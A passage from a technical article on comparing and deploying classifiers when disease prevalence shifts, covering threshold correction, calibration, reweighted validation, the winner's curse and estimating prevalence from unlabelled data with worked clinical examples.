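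AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, but choosing by AUC can still pick the less accurate scoring function, because AUC averages over all thresholds, most of which a team would never use. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.85 for A's scoring function and 0.91 for B's, so a team selecting by AUC would choose B's at any prevalence. At 10% prevalence, however, A's is 1.5 points more accurate at its best threshold.

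Another way to compare scoring functions is to set each to the same TPR. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect early cancer in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can become cancerous. Besides the AUC, the competition compared entries by their precision at a TPR of 90%, with 100 normal images for every cancerous one. Most entries had low precision. If two classifiers have the same TPR, the one with the lower FPR has the higher precision at every prevalence, so a change in prevalence cannot reverse their order. It can still change the precision itself, and B's falls from 90% on balanced data to 8% with 100 negatives for every positive. This comparison suits a clinic that insists on finding 90% of cancers, but a team that wants the fewest errors needs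 a different TPR at each prevalence.

### Class weights are mostly thresholds

Many teams tune class weights as a hyperparameter, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. Logistic regression minimises a loss summed over the training cases, so counting each infected case four times as much as each uninfected one is equivalent to including four copies of every infected patient. This quadruples the odds of infection in the training data, and therefore the odds that the model learns. Flagging everyone above 0.5 on the weighted model is then the same as flagging everyone above 0.2 on the unweighted one.

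The "balanced" option in common software weights each class inversely to its frequency. At 10% prevalence, an infected case then counts nine times as much as an uninfected one, which is exactly the correction for a rise to 50%. A candidate with no weights and one with balanced weights therefore behave much like A and B, as two thresholds on one scoring function. The unweighted candidate has the higher validation accuracy at 10% prevalence, so the team chooses it. This fixes the threshold for a population with 10% infected and discards the candidate that suits the outbreak, although the team believes it has tuned the model.

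Volpi and colleagues consider class weights probably one of the most interesting hyperparameters under prior probability shift, because trying a wider range of weights makes it more likely that some candidate suits the deployment data. A wider range helps only if the team selects for the deployment prevalence. If it selects on validation accuracy, it will tend to pick the weights that suit the validation prevalence, however many others it tries. A team that knows the deployment prevalence q can set each candidate's threshold for q before comparing them, which removes most of the difference between weights.

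Weighting the classes and moving the threshold are equivalent only if the model is flexible enough to learn the true probabilities. A straight-line boundary between curved classes can't fit well everywhere, and weights change where it fits best, so the weighted model may rank patients differently. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) gives some idea of how much this matters in practice. Musayev trained four families of model on 45 two-class tasks, 30 of them synthetic, and measured the gain in F1 over an unweighted model with a threshold of 0.5. Choosing the threshold on validation data raised F1 by 0.059 on average, while using both class weights and a chosen threshold raised it by 0.055.

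The second average leaves out a neural network, whose software accepts no class weights and which gained less from threshold tuning than the other three model families. By Musayev's figures, tuning the threshold alone gained about 0.067 on average over those three. Class weights therefore added nothing on average once the threshold was tuned, and may have slightly reduced performance. Prevalence was the same in training and testing, so the result supports treating class weights as a way of moving the threshold, but doesn't test either method when prevalence changes.

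Musayev also found that choosing a threshold from data works less well when positives are very rare. The gain peaked at 0.120 for tasks with 15 to 40 negatives per positive and fell to 0.045 for those with more than 100, plausibly because the validation set contained too few positives to locate the best threshold. The Bayes correction requires no threshold search, but it relies on the probabilities being right.

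### Why the scores have to be calibrated

A scoring function is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 10% of the patients who score 0.1 are infected. Suppose an overconfident neural network gives a score of 0.02 to a group of patients of whom 10% are infected. At 10% prevalence and a threshold of 0.5, its validation accuracy is the same as it would be with calibrated scores, because these patients are classified as uninfected whether they score 0.02 or 0.10.

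When prevalence rises to 50%, the correct probability for the group becomes 0.5. The correction raises the network's 0.02 only to 0.16, so the team passes patients who have a 50% chance of being infected. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the correction does not change the size of the error in the log odds (the logarithm of the odds), although the error in the probability may grow or shrink. Here the network's odds are too low by a factor of about 5.4 at both prevalences, while the error in probability grows from 0.08 to 0.34. The correction moves the threshold into a range of scores where errors did not previously affect decisions.

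This kind of overconfidence is common, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), and teams usually try to correct it with held-out labelled data. The most popular method for neural networks is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs (logits) by a constant T. With two classes, this divides the log odds by T, so a T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5 and reduces overconfidence.

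Temperature scaling, however, cannot correct for a change in prevalence. The correction multiplies the odds by a constant, which adds a constant to the log odds (2.2, the logarithm of 9, in the example). Temperature scaling instead divides the log odds by T. A patient with a probability of 0.5 has log odds of zero, which stay zero after division by any T, so no patient moves from one side of 0.5 to the other. With more classes, the class with the largest logit stays the same. A bias term, which is a separate constant added to each class's logit, can make the correction. Under prior probability shift, the right constant for a class is the logarithm of the ratio of its new prevalence to its old one.

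Bias terms also correct errors that existed before the shift. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) applied temperature scaling to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The average predicted probability of each class did not match the class's real share, even on new photographs from the same source. Adding a bias term for each class greatly reduced this error. Methods with bias terms also did best at adapting to new class shares in tests on handwritten digits, photographs and retinal scans.

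A team could easily miss this if it chose its calibration method by the usual measure, expected calibration error, which uses only the probability of the class the network predicts. Alexandari and colleagues report that earlier work had found a method with bias terms slightly worse than temperature scaling on that measure.

Probabilities that are well calibrated on the old data still need the correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows this with simulated data in which the exact probabilities are known. They are perfectly calibrated for the old class shares but wrong for the new ones. After correction they were almost perfectly calibrated again, and using estimated instead of true class shares made little difference.

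### Thirty medical imaging tasks

Godau and colleagues directly tested what happens when a team ignores a change in prevalence. They found large errors in estimated accuracy on 30 public medical image tasks, which have at least 1,000 images each and include X-rays, MRI scans, endoscopy and microscopy. They drew the deployment sets from held-out images and varied the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, from 1 to 10. The images within each class came from the same source, so only the prevalence changed.

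The first experiment compared the calibration error of uncalibrated networks with that of networks calibrated by temperature scaling, either alone or with added bias terms. Both methods were fitted with and without reweighting the calibration cases to the deployment prevalence. Calibration error grew with the imbalance ratio. Temperature scaling alone was not enough, even with reweighting, because it has no bias term to correct for the change in prevalence. Only bias terms and reweighting together kept the error close to zero up to a ratio of 10.

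The second experiment tested decisions on the 24 two-class tasks. Godau and colleagues tuned a threshold on the balanced data, transferred it to the deployment sets, and compared it with the best threshold for each set. The transferred thresholds fell further short of the best ones as the imbalance grew. When the team instead recalibrated the network to the deployment prevalence and chose the more probable class, expected cost fell by 25% on average compared with not recalibrating. If all mistakes cost the same, that means 25% fewer errors from the same scoring functions. The gain held when the team used slightly wrong prevalences, which matters because a real team has to estimate q. Choosing the more probable class was still not the best rule for F1 or for the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the correlation between predicted and true labels.

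The accuracy gaps of 0.18 and 0.41 between the balanced test data and deployment come from the third experiment. The table also lists the largest gaps for F1 and MCC.

| Score | Largest gap, not recalibrated | Largest gap, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| MCC | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The accuracy gap of 0.41 comes from the recalibrated networks, so it does not measure the harm of ignoring prevalence. Those networks' decisions may have improved even as their old accuracy scores became more misleading. For F1 and MCC, the networks without recalibration have the larger gaps.

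The journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), keeps the 30 tasks and the main conclusion that ignoring a shift can severely damage calibration, the decision threshold and performance estimates. It adds that a team can estimate the deployment prevalence accurately from data, and it proposes a workflow that adjusts a trained classifier without new labels. It says only that the workflow "could contribute" to better decisions and more reliable estimates than current practice. Jaspers and colleagues cite this work when they list the stages of deployment where prevalence shift matters most, which are recalibration, the decision rule and performance assessment, but not the choice between models.

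### An F1 advantage that came from the threshold

A misplaced threshold can also make one model look better than another when it isn't. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, found a clear example while testing a new way to train logistic regression. Their method pulls the coefficients towards values that a large language model suggested from descriptions of the features, rather than towards zero, the usual way to prevent overfitting. On a diabetes dataset, they trained on patients aged 29 or under and tested on older ones, so prevalence rose from 21% to 49.5%.

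With the threshold at 0.5, the new method beat the ordinary one by 0.089 in F1, with a confidence interval from 0.039 to 0.143. It also beat the ordinary one by 0.048 on a heart disease dataset where prevalence rose from 46% to 53%. All eight comparisons, covering four variants of the method on each of the two datasets, were statistically significant.

Langseth and colleagues then chose a threshold for each model, including the ordinary one, by cross-validation on the training population. On the diabetes data, the chosen threshold was 0.25 for every model, and none of the eight advantages remained significant. The ordinary model's F1 rose by 0.166 to 0.72, compared with the 0.65 that the new method had scored at a threshold of 0.5. The new method had produced higher probabilities, so a threshold of 0.5 happened to classify more of the older patients correctly.

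Langseth and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the younger patients and did not correct for the new prevalence. F1 favours a low threshold when positives are rare, and the older patients happened to need roughly that threshold. For accuracy, the Bayes correction would have put the threshold at about 0.22. If prevalence had fallen instead, a threshold tuned on the training population would have been too low, and the team would have needed to know or estimate the new prevalence, q, to do better. The age groups may also differ in more than prevalence, as they acknowledge.

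They recommend comparing models by measures that need no threshold, such as log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened. On the diabetes data the new method still had the lower log loss, 0.603 against 0.633. But a model whose probabilities are too high for the training population also gains on log loss when prevalence rises, for the same reason that it gained on F1. Applying the prior correction to both models before comparing them would show how much of the advantage is real. AUC is not affected by prevalence in this way, and the new method's lead on it was smaller, 0.780 against 0.773.

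## Reweighting validation results to a known prevalence

A team sometimes knows the deployment prevalence q in advance, for example from a hospital's records of how many patients turned out to be infected or from a health agency's survey. Otherwise, it can estimate q from unlabelled deployment data. Once it has a value for q, it can correct both the validation scores and the thresholds, then choose the candidate that is most accurate at q, without new labels or retraining.

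### Weighting each validation case

The team gives every positive validation case the weight q/p and every negative case the weight (1 − q)/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence in the validation set and q is the prevalence in deployment, then recomputes each candidate's accuracy. If 10% of validation patients are infected and 50% of deployment patients will be, each infected validation patient counts five times and each healthy one counts 0.56 times.

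In a validation set of 100 infected and 900 healthy patients, classifier A is right about 60 of the infected and 882 of the healthy. Its weighted count is 60 × 5 + 882 × 0.556 = 790 out of 1,000, or 79.0%. Classifier B is right about 90 of the infected and 810 of the healthy, so its weighted count is 90 × 5 + 810 × 0.556 = 900 out of 1,000, or 90.0%. These are the accuracies the two classifiers would have in the outbreak, so the team now chooses B.

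The weights replace the old prevalence p with the known prevalence q. A candidate's correctly classified positives make up p × TPR of the validation set, and multiplying by q/p gives q × TPR. Its correctly classified negatives make up (1 − p) × TNR, and multiplying by (1 − q)/(1 − p) gives (1 − q) × TNR. The weighted score is the sum of the two, which is the accuracy formula at prevalence q. A team that already has each candidate's TPR and TNR can use this formula without weighting the examples. Here p must be the validation prevalence, not the training prevalence.

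Some teams instead discard cases until the validation set has the deployment prevalence. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, points out that this is unnecessary, because the team can keep all its data and put the expected prevalences into the formula. In the example, a validation set with 50% infected patients would require discarding 800 of the 900 healthy patients, which would raise the standard error of B's estimated accuracy from 1.6 to 2.1 percentage points. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) notes that reweighting also requires only the class proportions at deployment, not a sample of deployment cases.

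A rough value of q is often enough. A and B are equally accurate at 21% prevalence, so a team that expects 50% and gets 35% still chooses correctly. When the true prevalence is near 21%, a wrong estimate can change the choice, but the loss in accuracy is small. For example, a team that expects 18% when the true prevalence is 25% picks A and loses 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Godau and colleagues also found that performance estimates made this way remained reliable when the assumed prevalence was slightly wrong.

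### Unequal costs

If a missed infection is worse than a false alarm, the team can reweight the expected cost per patient in the same way:

expected cost at q = cost of a miss × q × (1 − TPR) + cost of a false alarm × (1 − q) × (1 − TNR)

Suppose a miss has a loss of 5 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. When 10% of patients are infected, the expected loss per patient is 5 × 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.218 for A and 0.140 for B, so B is still the better choice.

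Ferrer shows that with two classes, the costs and prevalences matter only through the ratio of the cost of a miss times q to the cost of a false alarm times (1 − q). In the example this ratio is 0.5 to 0.9, the same as with equal costs and 36% infected. A team whose software reports only accuracy can therefore enter a prevalence of 36% instead of 10% and rank the classifiers correctly.

Ferrer also recommends dividing the expected cost by that of the best rule that ignores the patient's features. Here that rule is to flag nobody, which has an expected cost of 0.50 per patient, so A scores 0.44 and B scores 0.28. Dividing doesn't change the ranking, but a score above 1 would mean that a candidate is worse than using no classifier.

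### Correct the thresholds before comparing

Reweighting gives each candidate's accuracy at its current threshold, so a team that plans to change the thresholds should do so before reweighting. The earlier example of two scoring functions whose ROC curves cross, with the same thresholds and rates, shows what happens if the team reweights first. Suppose the prevalence of infection is 10% in validation and 50% in deployment.

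| Procedure | Score, A's function | Score, B's function | Chosen | Final accuracy in the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare at 10% with the old thresholds, then correct the winner's | 94.2% | 92.7% | A's | 82.5% |
| Reweight to 50% with the old thresholds, then correct the winner's | 79.0% | 71.5% | A's | 82.5% |
| Correct both thresholds, then reweight to 50% | 82.5% | 90.0% | B's | 90.0% |

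The team in the second row knows q and uses the right weights, but it still ends up 7.5 points below what it could have achieved. Its reweighted scores are correct for the old thresholds, which it then changes. Lowering the threshold adds 18.5 points for B's scoring function and only 3.5 for A's, so the ranking of A and B depends on whether the team compares them before or after this change.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* combines both steps in a score called prior-adjusted maximum accuracy. The score weights each validation case by its class and classifies the case using its probability after the Bayes correction to q. A second version also includes unequal error costs. Both versions rely on calibrated classifier scores, so the team should calibrate each candidate first, preferably on labelled cases not used in the comparison.

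This preparation seems to be rare. Godau and colleagues reviewed 53 publications from 2020 to early 2023 that used any of their datasets. Only one explicitly mentioned recalibration, and about three quarters did not report how they turned scores into decisions.

If a supplier's product outputs only yes or no, the team cannot change its threshold, so reweighting its decisions as they are gives the right comparison.

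### The ancestor of the method

Reweighted validation comes from a method for covariate shift, where only the distribution of inputs changes. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) multiplied the error on each held-out case by the density of its input in deployment divided by its density in training. They proved that this gives an almost unbiased estimate of the deployment error for any loss function and learning method. The proof uses the same cancellation as above, with the training density in place of p.

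They tested it by fitting straight lines to a curve, with the deployment inputs largely beyond the training inputs. They used cross-validation to choose among eleven settings for how strongly to weight the training cases. Over 1,000 repetitions, the settings chosen by ordinary cross-validation had an average deployment error of 0.356. Those chosen by the weighted version averaged 0.077, close to the 0.069 average for the best setting in each repetition.

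An unbiased estimate can still be far off on any one validation set. Under covariate shift, the weights can be very large where deployment cases are common and validation cases are rare, and *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes that the variance has no upper bound. In simulations with small samples, Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, found that most validation sets gave an estimate of the error that was slightly too low, and a few gave one that was much too high. Although the average was right, the settings chosen from individual sets were not. The effect nearly disappeared with 32 cases in their one-dimensional example, but they expect harder problems to need more. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) reduces the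 variance by adding a correction term called a control variate, and reports better choices of hyperparameters as a result.

No weighting can help when deployment cases are unlike anything in the validation data. Under prior probability shift, this happens when a class is missing from the validation data. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, found a similar problem on seven engineering datasets. Gains from tuning on the original data predicted gains under a mild shift, but their correlation with gains under a severe shift, mostly to conditions outside the training range, was 0.04.

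Prior probability shift is otherwise the easier case because a two-class problem has only two weights, though they can still be large. If 10 of 1,000 validation patients are infected and the team reweights to 50%, each of the 10 counts fifty times.

### How noisy the reweighted score is

The TPR is a proportion measured on n₁ positive cases, so its variance is TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁, the usual formula for repeated coin tosses. The TNR has the same formula with the n₀ negative cases. The two groups contain different patients, so the variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight in the accuracy formula:

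variance of reweighted accuracy = q² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − q)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/n₀

The table gives the square root of this, the standard error, for classifier A with 1,000 validation patients.

| Infected patients in the validation set | Reweighted to 10% | Reweighted to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

With 100 infected patients, the team can measure A's accuracy at 10% prevalence to within about 1.3 percentage points (two standard errors). At 50% prevalence the margin is about 5 points, and almost all of it comes from uncertainty about A's accuracy on the infected patients, so adding another 10,000 healthy patients would hardly reduce it.

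Datasets often contain very few positive cases. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) compares systems on many findings, some with only 3 to 21 positive examinations in a dataset, and concludes that sampling noise dominates the estimates for those findings. With three positives, the measured TPR can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

Even a noisy reweighted score can be better than a precise score at the wrong prevalence. Suppose q is 30%, where B is 3.4 points more accurate than A, and B flags everyone A flags plus some others. Reweighting picks the wrong classifier in about 1% of validation sets with 100 infected patients among 1,000, and in about 20% of those with only 10. Ordinary validation accuracy picks the wrong one almost every time in both cases. For a small change in prevalence that does not cross q*, though, the weights may only add noise.

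### Why the winner's score is too high

The noise affects the choice as well as the estimate. Suppose sixteen candidates all have A's true rates, and their measurement errors are independent. The highest of the sixteen scores is on average 1.77 standard errors above the truth. The winner's accuracy, reweighted to 50% prevalence, would look 4.4 points better than it is with 100 infected patients, and about 14 points better with 10. If the candidates are not equally good, a mediocre one with a lucky score can be chosen over the best.

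Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, explain that it is worst when many candidates are close competitors. They construct a confidence interval for the winner that accounts for this effect. It is wide when several candidates are nearly tied and approaches the ordinary interval when one is clearly ahead.

Real candidate classifiers make many of the same mistakes, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. An unusually easy validation set raises every score without favouring any candidate. Only noise that differs between candidates can make one score highest by luck.

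Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the winner's curse in language models that rewrite their own instructions. A model proposes four rewrites, scores them on a small set of tasks, and keeps the best if it beats the current instruction. For the first rewrites that the models kept, the gain on the selection tasks exceeded the gain on 600 held-out tasks by an average of 9.1 points with 16 selection tasks, 3.2 with 64, and 0.1 with 256. Reusing the same tasks over many rounds increased the error, and the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 tasks and 1 to 5 with 256.

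A classifier with an inflated validation score may still be the right choice. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) counted a loss only when the search had found a setting that was better on test data and then replaced it with a worse one. They reanalysed the records of seven large studies, leaving out runs in which tuning gained almost nothing over the starting settings. About 60% of the remaining runs had no such loss. In about 10%, the final choice was worse on test data than the first setting tried. The share varied greatly between studies. Prevalence did not change systematically, so these losses come from noise. Reweighting to a higher prevalence with few positives adds noise, so it would probably lead to such losses more often than an unweighted search on the same data.

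A separate test set fixes the inflated score. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024) treat it as the basic rule for splitting data in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*. The team has to reweight the test score to q as well, so the test set also needs enough positives. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh tasks removed the average bias of the reported gain but left single estimates off by about 6 points.

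A fresh test set corrects the reported figure but not the choice of classifier. A better choice requires a less noisy comparison or fewer candidates. Trying a hundred thresholds for each scoring function and keeping the best adds candidates, which is one reason to calculate the threshold from q instead.

### Comparing candidates on the same cases

The team can remove some of the noise for free by looking only at the cases on which two candidates disagree. A patient whom both classify correctly, or both misclassify, says nothing about which is better. Hu and Tang give the variance of the difference between two scores on n shared cases as (d − Δ²)/n, where d is the share of cases on which exactly one candidate is right and Δ is the true difference. With a change of prevalence, the team applies this to each class separately:

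variance of the difference = q² × (d₁ − Δ₁²)/n₁ + (1 − q)² × (d₀ − Δ₀²)/n₀

Here d₁ and Δ₁ are for the positives, and d₀ and Δ₀ are for the negatives. If B flags everyone that A flags, they disagree on 30% of infected patients and 8% of healthy ones. With 100 infected and 900 healthy patients, the 11-point difference after reweighting to 50% prevalence has a standard error of 2.3 points. If the team had scored A and B on separate groups of patients, each of this size, the standard error would be 2.9 points. Using the same patients reduces the standard error more when the candidates are nearly alike, such as the same model trained with two learning rates.

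Ferrer and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which needs no formula. The team draws many new validation sets at random from its own cases, with repeats, and recomputes the difference between the candidates each time. If nearly all the differences favour one candidate, the lead is probably real. For reweighted scores, the team should draw positives and negatives separately to keep their numbers fixed. If one patient contributed several images, it should draw whole patients, or the interval will be too narrow. A significant lead over the runner-up is weaker evidence when the team picked the winner from fifty candidates on the same cases.

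### How many positives to label

The same formula gives the number of labels the team needs. Suppose the team wants to detect a difference of 2 points at q = 50% between two candidates that disagree on 10% of the positives, and it has enough negatives that their part of the variance is negligible. For the difference to be two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.01, so n₁ must be at least 0.25 × 0.10/0.01², or 250 positives. If the team labels patients at random, it must label about 2,500 at 10% prevalence and 25,000 at 1%.

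Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2012) reach similar numbers in *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models*. They find that testing one good but imperfect classifier usually takes 75 to 100 cases, and that showing one classifier to be better than another often takes hundreds. The cases must be independent. In their data on blood and tumour cells, the model recognised 91% of one tumour cell line when they treated each measurement as a separate case, but 31% when they kept all measurements from the same batch of cells together. A team with 250 images from 12 infected patients therefore has closer to 12 positives than 250.

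Since the weights correct for the class proportions in the validation set, the team can choose those proportions freely. In the noise table above, using 500 infected and 500 healthy patients instead of 100 and 900 halves the standard error at 50% prevalence. But the extra positives must be typical of their class. If they all come from intensive care, the measured TPR will be the TPR for severe infections, and class weights can't correct that.

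Finding positives to label often takes the most work. In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) use the classifier's scores to choose which cases to label, then weight the labelled cases to correct for that selection. On two large image collections, this took up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. They could estimate a classifier's F1 with a variance of 0.005 from as few as 100 labels. The standard error is then about 0.07, which is small enough to reject a poor classifier but too large to separate candidates whose F1 scores differ by a few points.

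## Estimating the deployment prevalence from unlabelled data

Reweighting and threshold correction both need a value for the deployment prevalence, q. A team without hospital records or a survey can estimate q from the unlabelled deployment cases, which is called quantification. A quantifier has to get the share of infected patients right, but it doesn't have to identify which patients are infected. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) gives the example of a virus that evolves resistance to an antibody treatment. Laboratories can't test every sample for resistance, but they can sequence many of them. Researchers can train a classifier on the tested samples, use it to label the sequences, and estimate from those labels how common resistance has become.

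### Why counting flagged cases gives the wrong share

The obvious estimate is the share of cases that the classifier flags. That share includes the false alarms and leaves out the misses, so its error is

flagged share − q = (1 − q) × FPR − q × (1 − TPR)

False alarms and misses cancel at only one prevalence, which is about 5% for classifier A (TPR 0.60, FPR 0.02). When 50% of patients are infected, A flags only 31% of all patients.

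An error of this size can change the choice of classifier. At 30% infected, A flags 19.4% of patients. A team that took this figure for the prevalence would think it was below the 21% crossing, keep A, and lose 3.4 points of accuracy. It would wrongly keep A at any prevalence between 21% and 33%. The share of patients B flags overestimates the prevalence when infections are rare. For example, B flags 18% of patients when 10% are infected.

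*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. One week in January, it flags 5% of patients. The real share is probably higher, because a classifier trained when pneumonia was rare tends to label doubtful cases as negative.

### The adjusted count

The flagged share is an average of the TPR and the FPR, weighted by prevalence:

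flagged share = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR

Under prior probability shift, the TPR and FPR from the validation set still hold in deployment, so q is the only unknown. Solving for it gives

q = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If A flags 31% of a batch, the estimate is (0.31 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.50, which is correct. This estimate is usually called the adjusted count, and Tasche traces the idea to work from the 1960s. It requires the two rates from labelled validation cases and the flagged share from the unlabelled batch. Since it uses no probabilities, it also works with a product that outputs only yes or no.

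Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies every error in the flagged share. For A, an error of 1 point in the flagged share becomes 1.7 points in the estimate. For a poor classifier with a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.20, it becomes 10 points. If the two rates are equal, the flagged share is the same at every prevalence, so it can't be used to estimate q.

The team can estimate prevalence with any classifier, including one it would not deploy. B's true and false positive rates differ by 0.80, so the correction magnifies errors in its flagged share by a factor of only 1.25. If A and B are the same scoring function with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1, B gives the more precise estimate when more than about 13% of patients are infected, even though A misclassifies fewer patients up to 21%. Below 13%, B's many false alarms make its flagged share so noisy that the smaller magnification does not make up for the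 noise.

The formula can also give impossible answers. When 1% of patients are infected, A flags 2.6 patients in 100 on average, but in about a quarter of batches of 100 it flags one or none, which makes the estimate negative. Teams usually replace a negative estimate with zero, which makes the estimates too high on average. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, simulated a hard case with a weak classifier, 50 unlabelled cases and a true prevalence of 5%. The average estimates of ten methods ranged from 8% to 18%, and Tasche thinks replacing negative values with zero is the likely cause.

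### Inverting a confusion matrix

With more than two classes, the team needs the share of each true class that receives each label, which is the confusion matrix. Here are invented figures for the three-class classifier G, whose recalls are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.55:

| Label given | Healthy patients | Flu patients | Pneumonia patients | All patients in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
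| Flu | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Pneumonia | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The team measures the three middle columns on the validation set and the last one on the unlabelled batch. Each row is an equation. In the first, 0.85 times the healthy share, plus 0.05 times the flu share, plus 0.10 times the pneumonia share equals 0.47. Solving the three equations gives 50% healthy, 10% flu and 40% pneumonia.

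Counting labels would have given estimates of 28% flu and 25% pneumonia. G is the most accurate of the three classifiers F, G and H at that mix, but H is the most accurate at the real mix, 8.5 points ahead of G.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* calls this method black-box shift estimation, because the classifier may be of any kind, even biased or uncalibrated. The method estimates each class's new prevalence divided by its old one, which is the weight that reweighted validation needs. The paper also proves an upper bound on the squared error of these weights. The bound shrinks in proportion to the number of labelled and unlabelled cases, and to the square of a measure of how well the classifier separates the classes. If that measure halves, the team needs four times as much data for the same guarantee.

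The same equations can also show whether the prevalence has changed. Under prior probability shift, and if the matrix is invertible, the class shares change if and only if the shares of predicted labels change. The team can therefore compare the predicted labels on the validation set with those on the new batch, using a standard two-sample test. Classifier A flags 7.8% of patients when 10% are infected, so a batch in which it flags 31% is a clear warning that the prevalence has changed.

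### When the shares cannot be identified

Sometimes more than one set of group shares fits the same data. Suppose a fourth group of patients, with both flu and pneumonia, receives each label at a rate exactly halfway between the rates for flu patients and pneumonia patients. Replacing 20 patients from this group with 10 flu patients and 10 pneumonia patients would leave the overall share of each label unchanged. The equations therefore have many solutions, even though no two groups receive labels at the same rates.

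Linear independence rules this out. It means that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) states the condition for the distributions of the features within each class. With two classes, it requires only that the two distributions differ. The adjusted count has a stricter requirement: the distribution of the classifier's predicted labels must differ between the classes, so its TPR must not equal its FPR.

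If a classifier gives flu and pneumonia patients the same labels in the same proportions, a team cannot estimate the two shares separately from those labels. It may still be able to do so from the classifier's probabilities, if these differ between the two groups, or by using another classifier that tells them apart. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, no method can separate the two shares. The team also needs validation cases from every class that occurs in deployment, as it did for reweighting.

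### Expectation-maximisation

The adjusted count treats a patient with a score of 0.51 the same as one with 0.99. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a method that uses the scores themselves. It applies expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for estimating quantities that depend on unobserved data, which here are the labels. The method takes a predicted probability for each unlabelled case and the prevalence for which those probabilities are correct. It returns an estimate of q and a corrected probability for each case.

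Suppose A and B are again one calibrated scoring function, and that it gives only three different scores.

| Score | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of infected patients with this score | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of uninfected patients with this score | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| Share of a batch with 50% infected | 31% | 19% | 50% |

The scores are correct at the validation prevalence of 10%. EM starts from that prevalence and repeats two steps:

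1. Correct every patient's probability for the current estimate of q, using the Bayes formula for prior odds.
2. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate of q.

In the first round no correction is necessary, and the average score is 30%. The team then corrects the scores from 10% to 30% prevalence, which raises 0.77 to 0.93, 0.29 to 0.62 and 0.01 to 0.05. The corrected scores average 43%. The next rounds give 48% and 49%, and the estimate settles at 50%, where correcting the scores and averaging them gives 50% again.

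With enough unlabelled cases and correct probabilities, EM finds the true prevalence. Tasche (2017) proves that, under prior probability shift, both EM and the adjusted count give the exact prevalence when applied to the whole population, while a rival iterative method, CDE-Iterate, does not. Tasche treats exactness on the whole population as a minimum requirement, since it does not determine how large the errors are in a small batch.

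EM becomes unreliable when the probabilities are wrong. Suppose an overconfident network doubles the log odds of every score, so that 0.77 becomes 0.92, 0.29 becomes 0.15 and 0.01 becomes almost zero. On the same batch, EM now gives a prevalence of 40% instead of 50%. The adjusted count at a threshold of 0.5 still gives 50%, because no patient's score has crossed the threshold.

More data will not remove the error caused by poor calibration. Jeong, An and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, studied classifiers that adapt to a stream of unlabelled cases. They split the error into a part that vanishes over time and a part that depends on the quality of the calibration. Their method uses a separate calibrated classifier only to estimate the prevalence, so the classifier that makes the decisions doesn't need good probabilities for that purpose.

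A few cases that belong to no known class do limited damage to the prevalence estimate. EM computes the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the prevalence that makes the observed batch most probable. Lecestre proves that the harm to this estimate depends on how many such cases there are, not on what they look like. The proof does not cover a change in what infected patients look like, which can mislead all of these methods.

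### Where EM helped and where it hurt

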